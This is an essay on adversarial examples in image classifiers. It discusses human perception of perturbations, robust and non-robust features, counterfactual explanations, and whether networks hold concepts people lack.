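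But people may not be responding to the same part of the perturbation as the network. Goh's work on leakage showed that a perturbation towards "cat" also moves robust features slightly. This might explain all of the human bias, perhaps through a marginally more pointed ear, while the non-robust features explain nearly all of the network's change of answer. A comparison of the two kinds of network at 16 steps offers weak evidence for this. People found perturbations from the second kind more convincing, and these contained more edges, often along outlines already in the picture. People's preferences for individual images also correlated weakly (0.16) with the strength of those edges.

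### Perturbations made with robust networks

If people respond mainly to robust features, a network that relies on such features should produce perturbations that affect people more. In a study of 119 people, Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from an adversarially trained network changed most people's answers. They also tested whether these perturbations could make people see a chosen animal. With the largest perturbations, people reported the chosen animal 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing among nine animals. Perturbations from an ordinary network had no such effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the chosen animal within the same size limit.

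In follow-up tests, people stopped seeing the original category about as often when the pictures were shown for 0.8 seconds as when they were shown for 0.1 seconds, so the time limit did not explain the effect. Still, people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a network of the same robust type did.

A very slight effect on people could explain both the bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found and the lack of any effect from the ordinary network's perturbations in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. Gaziv and colleagues asked people to name the animal, so the visible animal could outweigh a faint influence that comparing two versions of one photograph would reveal.

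At smaller sizes, the evidence comes from attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues showed to three members of their research team. On average, these raters got about 64 per cent of the 2,629 images right. Using their answers and those of a language model that accepts images, the researchers judged that 727 images no longer fitted their original labels. For 39 per cent of these, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The three raters knew about the project and are too few to represent people in general, but the shared errors suggest that some perturbations add visible signs of a particular wrong class.

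Such a picture is no longer an adversarial example as defined here, because people see a relevant change. These studies therefore show that people can perceive much of what a robust network responds to, but they provide little evidence about what changed the ordinary network's answer in the running case. The comparison by Reznik and colleagues showed that the overlap is only partial even with robust networks.

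### Practice, and finding the feature

People might learn to use features that they cannot use at first. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with television static, people chose which of eight images matched a label, and their accuracy rose over the eight trials. The researchers suggest that familiarity with such images might help people decipher them. But the same eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so people could also have improved without seeing anything new in the static, by ruling out images they had already matched with other labels.

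Training helps people see some signals they initially miss, such as the differences between male and female retinas, but researchers had already described those differences in words. A convincing test for non-robust features would train people on one set of perturbed photographs and test them on another, with target classes chosen at random so that the visible animal gave no clue. An even better test would use unperturbed photographs. If the features predict "cat" in ordinary pictures, people who had learned to use the features should be able to sort those pictures by them, even with the more obvious signs removed.

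People could also study the perturbation itself. According to Elsayed and colleagues, observers cannot recognise any meaningful structure in a magnified version of the panda perturbation. By contrast, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that perturbations from several standard attacks contain features people can identify, even when nobody designed the attack to produce them. Both could be true, since a pattern that people cannot see in one perturbation may be clear in others or after further processing.

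Even a recognisable shape in a perturbation may not be what changed the network's answer. Suppose someone magnifies the perturbation from the altered dog photograph and finds faint whiskers. To show that the whiskers matter, they would have to remove them and see whether the network goes back to "dog", then add only the whiskers to other photographs of dogs and see whether it answers "cat". If the network still answered "cat" in the first test and "dog" in the second, the whiskers would be something people can see but the network hardly uses.

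## In what sense the behaviour is intelligible

Behaviour is intelligible in the causal sense if we can name the property of the input that produced the output. We can test whether whiskers were that property by removing them from one perturbation and adding them to other photographs. The same test would work for a smudge that has nothing to do with cats, so even a pure malfunction can be intelligible in this sense.

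### Explaining a malfunction

The small network stored "frog" so close to "cat" that adding frog evidence to a picture of a dog changed its answer to "cat". Each unit of frog evidence reduces the dog score's lead over the cat score by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The lead was 0.2, so the answer changes once the frog evidence exceeds 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. With this calculation, we can predict the network's answer for any amount of frog evidence. The causal explanation is complete, but it gives no reason to think that the picture shows a cat.

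The same goes for Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares, which stopped training early to test the explanation that memorising labels had made the network fragile.

Causal explanations are harder to find for photographs. Researchers can trace all the millions of calculations that led from the pixels to the answer, but this does not identify which property of the image caused the answer. Standard attacks also change more than they need to, so researchers would have to reduce the perturbation to the part that changed the answer.

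### When a pattern counts as a reason

In the stricter, evidential sense, the pattern must raise the score for "cat", and it must do so because it was associated with that label in training. Feature-based adversarial examples meet both conditions, while the frog evidence meets only the first.

A perturbation can change a predictive feature without making the answer intelligible in this sense. Goh's containments, such as the sum of pointed ears and a meaningless flicker, are predictive by definition. But if an attacker changes only the flicker, the answer "cat" does not make sense as a response to evidence. A perturbation can also change a predictive pattern that does not cause the answer. For example, Nakkiran's special perturbations may have strengthened signs of dogs, but the network still answered "cat".

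A network can also use a pattern that predicts nothing as evidence. Suppose a white square in the training set was mislabelled "black". The random speckle on that square then appeared with the label "black" once, by chance. If the network later responds to similar speckle, we can see where the response came from, but the speckle doesn't predict the labels of new squares.

| What changed the answer | Predicts the new label in ordinary images? | Causal sense | Evidential sense | Human grasp |
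|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faint pattern common in photographs of cats | Yes | Yes, once someone isolates it | Yes | Not by looking, but perhaps by measuring |
| A compression setting common in photographs of cats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by measuring |
| A flicker that the network adds to the pointedness of the ears | No, only the sum does | Yes | No | Yes, from a description |
| Frog evidence stored close to "cat" | No | Yes | No | Yes, if people can recognise it |
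| Speckle memorised from one mislabelled image | No | Yes | Barely | Yes, by comparison with that image |

Even when the pattern is a reason to answer "cat", we may still wonder why it outweighed everything that indicates a dog. We can calculate this exactly for the artificial population with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones. A typical dog's strong feature favours "dog" by 19 to one. If an attacker gives the weak features values typical of cats, together they favour "cat" by about 66 million to one. The combined odds are about 3.5 million to one for "cat", so anyone who knew only the unattacked population should give the same answer as the classifier.

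Nobody has done this calculation for photographs. It depends on the weak features varying independently, and if fine patterns tend to occur together, a network that counts each one separately will give them too much weight. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, thinks adversarial examples clearly show that networks often fail to learn which features matter most. He argues that even if a classifier treats a panda's texture as a gibbon's, the panda's shape should outweigh it. If he is right, the evidential explanation shows why the score for "cat" rose, but not why it ended up higher than the score for "dog".

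### The loan and the photograph

One way to explain a decision is to say what would have changed it. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed giving such counterfactual explanations to people affected by an algorithm's decisions. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) discusses Wachter and colleagues' example of a bank that refuses someone a loan. The bank explains that the applicant's income was £30,000 and that it would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000.

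To find an explanation like this, a program starts from the original application *x* and searches for the input *x′* at the smallest distance *d*(*x*, *x′*) for which the model gives the desired answer. If *x* is instead the photograph of the dog and the desired answer is "cat", the same search produces an adversarial example. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

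By analogy with the loan, the altered photograph should explain the network's answer to the original. The explanation would be that the network answered "dog" because certain pixels did not have slightly different values, which is true but hardly seems to explain anything. Browne and Swift call this difference between the two cases the "explanatory divide".

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", but suggested two reasons for treating it differently from a counterfactual explanation. The first is that most attacks change many input values slightly, whereas a good explanation involves only a few. Browne and Swift reply that some attacks change a single pixel and still explain nothing. The second is that altered images lie outside the space of real images, so they do not show how things might have been. Browne and Swift point out that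 such images have fooled networks even after being printed and photographed, and that manipulated pictures are common anyway.

Browne and Swift answer that the loan explanation works because its terms mean something to the applicant. People know what income is and why a bank might care about it. The redness of one pixel has no such meaning, so learning that a redder pixel would have changed a picture's label does not help. Browne and Swift think that counterfactual explanations could work for images if researchers knew what a network's internal units stood for. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" but would have labelled it "car" if the activity of a unit that responds to hubcaps had been 0.87 instead of 0.32. They admit that such units are hard to find. Researchers have found one that responds to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responds to cats, foxes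 and cars.

Whether a change means anything to people also depends on the network. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), perturbations made with robust networks tend to contain visible features of the target class. The input is still a list of pixels and the search is the same, but a person could now describe the result in words, such as "the network would have classified the image as a cat if the ears had been more pointed."

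### Misclassification as the difference

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, instead requires an adversarial example to be misclassified, whereas the model may be right or wrong about a counterfactual. He imagines a classifier that is right about every image that has a correct label. If we took a picture of a "3" and searched for the nearest picture that this classifier labels "9", we would find one that really shows a 9. That picture would be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly.

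A smaller difference, in his view, is that an adversarial example only has to lie within some distance of the original, whereas a counterfactual must be as close to it as possible. Otherwise the counterfactual may include changes that were not needed to alter the decision. If the bank presented an alternative application with a higher income and a different gender, the applicant might conclude that gender had affected the decision when it had not.

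Freiesleben argues against Browne and Swift by pointing out that researchers have made adversarial examples from loan applications, where every number has a meaning, and apparently meaningful counterfactuals from images. In his own example of an attack on a lending program, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has.

We can use a version of this case to compare the two accounts. Suppose a bank's program adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to eight times her number of pets, and grants the loan if the total is at least 45. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and no pets falls short by 15. She would get the loan if she had an income of £45,000 or two pets. If the measure of distance treats £1,000 and one pet as equal steps, having two pets is the closer alternative, because it is two steps away and the higher income is 15. If it treats £10,000 and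 one pet as equal steps, the higher income is closer, because it is only 1.5 steps away.

If she falsely claims two pets and gets the loan, but is no more likely to repay it, the program has misclassified her. This is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. It is also a good explanation, because it shows that the program's decision depends on how many pets an applicant reports, which someone checking the bank's methods would want to know. Freiesleben notes that misclassified counterfactuals are useful for finding faults in a model and for contesting its decisions.

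A counterfactual can also fail to explain a network's answer even when the network classifies it correctly. For example, a network that detects edited photographs could correctly answer "edited" after an invisible perturbation, but people who compared the original and edited photographs would still not know what the network had responded to.

Misclassification therefore distinguishes adversarial examples from other counterfactuals, but it doesn't account for why the others explain and adversarial examples don't. Browne and Swift's answer accounts for this better. It is also compatible with Freiesleben's definitions, since he counts a counterfactual as an explanation only if someone presents it in a way people can understand. The altered dog image is misclassified, but it fails to explain because nobody can say what the change amounts to.

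Adversarial examples made of recognisable features do not have this problem. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) judges interpretability by whether people can predict which combinations of natural features will make a network fail. In one example, a network classifies images that combine a bee and a traffic light as "fly". Someone who understands this can look for other combinations that might have the same effect.

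### Alien concepts

If people have no words for the pattern, perhaps the network has a concept that people lack. Freiesleben takes this possibility seriously in his chapter on human concepts. For him, having a concept mainly means being able to sort things by it fairly well and to perform certain tasks with it. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time, and a hundred years ago it did not include "smartphone".

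Freiesleben's example is a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It might use their shapes, or signs that people also use, such as shoelaces. It might also use a texture typical of sweaters that people ignore, or something peculiar to the collection of training images, such as the background. Engineers often get good results by reusing parts of a trained network for a new task, and he takes this as evidence that networks learn more than the peculiarities of one collection. He relies on Ilyas and colleagues for the claim that some of what networks learn is not human, and speculates that people use only a small share of the useful concepts.

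Showing that a network has a particular concept of this kind is much harder. By Freiesleben's standard, part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept and removing that part takes away the corresponding ability. He finds that the published evidence is weak even for human concepts. One well-known method compares the region of an image that a unit responds to with the region where people see, say, an aeroplane. It counted a match even when the overlap was only 4 per cent of the total area the two regions covered. Another method needs labelled examples of the concept, which are hard to supply for a concept no person has.

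*Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022) explains why examples would not be enough in any case. Pictures of aeroplanes are also pictures of tubes with wings, so a set of pictures cannot determine which of these a unit stands for. A researcher who collected images perturbed towards "cat" would have the same problem, and could not even be sure that the images all shared one pattern.

Boge would not call such patterns concepts. He thinks a concept must combine with other concepts in different ways, remain available when its object is absent, and become richer as its owner learns more. One of his examples is Alex, a parrot who could answer questions about whether two objects he had never seen before had the same colour or the same shape. Boge thinks that present networks probably lack such connections, but that they can still contain what he calls a *functional concept proxy*. This is something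 that plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task within a given set, but fails to do so in at least one task outside it.

Some of Boge's evidence comes from a network that generates pictures. When researchers switched off units associated with trees, fewer trees appeared, so those units functioned partly like a concept of trees. But the network also produced meaningless greyish-violet smudges in its pictures of bedrooms. According to Boge, this suggests that it had learned which pixels tend to occur together and not what a bed is.

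Freiesleben and Boge disagree partly about what counts as a concept. Freiesleben's two conditions are easier to satisfy than Boge's, and a network could satisfy them with what Boge would call a proxy. Boge also accepts that a proxy may succeed at tasks where no human concept does. Both therefore accept that a network might make good use of a property that people cannot yet think about.

### The police officer and the make-up

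Boge uses an analogy to argue against the idea that adversarial examples reveal alien concepts. In it, an escaped convict puts on a tiny bit of make-up and gets past a police officer who has never seen him in person. Boge thinks it would be contrived to say that the officer has alien concepts, and that we would sooner suspect sudden dementia.

However, whether a change is tiny depends on how we measure it. Make-up that we can barely see might be obvious to an officer who could see ultraviolet light. Random smears would have little effect on the officer, just as random noise has little effect on a network, so the convict would need a make-up artist who had studied this officer closely.

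Boge's analogy also involves only one officer. Suppose instead that officers who trained separately in different cities all mistook the convict for the same local baker, and that recruits could recognise the real baker after studying only photographs of people in make-up, each labelled with the name of the person officers had mistaken them for. We would conclude that the make-up reproduced something about the baker's face. Transfer between networks and the shifted-label experiment provide similar evidence about feature-based adversarial examples. The analogy fits bug-type examples better, because they correspond to make-up that fools only one officer, and recruits would learn nothing about the baker from it.

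Boge also cites evidence that networks trained to withstand one kind of attack often fail against another, such as simulated snow. Heavier snow is not generally more likely to fool them, even though it hides more of the object. These results are hard to reconcile with the networks having a stable concept of any kind, at least for those images.

The analogy is partly right, because the network ignored the dog's muzzle just as the officer ignored the convict's height, build and walk. This is a good reason to deny that the network has *our* concept of a cat, but it does not rule out some other concept, since an officer with an unfamiliar concept could also ignore what we find obvious.

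### Success without a concept

Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was actually responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers call it a Clever Hans problem when a network relies on cues that will fail elsewhere. Boge describes the opposite, the *Actually Smart Hans Problem*, in which a network succeeds because of features that hold widely but for which science has no concept. Scientists can then predict something without understanding it. He quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, who said that AlphaFold had improved predictions of protein structure but had not directly increased understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

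One of his examples shows why looking inside the network may not help. Researchers trained a network to predict a pendulum's future positions from its past ones, forcing all the information through a layer of three units. One unit tracked the damping, which slows the pendulum, and another tracked the spring constant, which measures the force pulling it back. The third was barely active. The researchers could recognise these quantities because physicists already used them, so they knew what to plot the units against. If a unit had tracked an unknown quantity, they would have had nothing to compare it with.

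A study in particle physics had the same limitation. Researchers removed the information about a particle's mass from simulated data, and a network that had been identifying the particle then did no better than chance. This was good evidence that the network had relied on the mass, but the researchers could run the test only because they had thought of mass.

The problem need not be permanent. Researchers eventually found differences between male and female retinas that they could describe and teach. Boge mentions an older case from physics. Rydberg's formula described the spacing of spectral lines without the concepts that Bohr later used to explain it, and Bohr said the formula had strongly influenced his model of the atom. But Boge doubts that scientists will always find the concepts they need, particularly if a network's success depends on many new ones at once.

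Boge thinks the problem is worse if networks have only proxies for concepts, because then they could not explain their features to us. This part of his argument concerns systems from around 2022, and he allows that later ones might have concepts. An ordinary image classifier only outputs scores for labels, so it could not explain anything to us even if it had concepts.

We cannot tell from the altered dog alone which of the two problems we have. The network is like Clever Hans if the cat pattern holds only in one collection of photographs, but if the pattern holds wherever there are cats, the network may be using something about cats that zoologists have missed.

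### Faithful explanations and meaningful ones

An explanation of a network's output is faithful if it cites what determined that output. Ilyas and colleagues hold that no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people while the network relies on non-robust features. They criticise methods that build in assumptions about what a good explanation looks like, because such methods hide features that the network uses.

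Suppose people can see only the strong feature in the population with a hundred weak features, and someone explains the best classifier's answers as following that feature. The explanation would match the classifier's answers on about 95 per cent of unaltered images, but on only about 6 per cent of images with shifted weak features. Someone who tested the explanation only on unaltered images would have little reason to doubt it.

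People can understand weak features, or traces of file compression, without seeing them, so an explanation that cites them can be both faithful and meaningful. The claim that no explanation can be both is plausible only if a meaningful explanation must cite features that people can see in the picture.

Ilyas and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that researchers cannot pursue explanations of both kinds independently of how they train the network. This is easier to accept. Adversarial training, for example, produces networks whose perturbations people can partly describe, though the networks are somewhat less accurate.

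To make sense of features that nobody can describe, Buckner suggests drawing on the different merits that philosophers of science distinguish in explanations. Being easy for people to grasp, which he calls "cognitive salience", is only one of them. Others are precision, factual accuracy, fit with background theory, and insensitivity to background conditions, meaning that the explanation still holds when circumstances change. It can be worth giving up some of one merit to gain more of another.

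Buckner can accept the claim that such explanations mean little to people, because he suggests only that this does not make them worthless. An explanation that cites the cat pattern can be accurate if the pattern changed the answer, and precise if a computer can calculate how strongly the pattern is present. It does less well on the other merits. A small perturbation can reverse the pattern, so the explanation is sensitive to background conditions. It also cannot fit with a theory of what cats look like until someone finds out whether the pattern comes from the cats, the camera or the network.

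How much it matters that people cannot picture a pattern depends on who needs the explanation. An engineer who wants to predict a classifier's failures may be satisfied with a precise measurement of the pattern. Someone who has been refused a loan needs an explanation she can understand, because otherwise she cannot tell what to change or contest.
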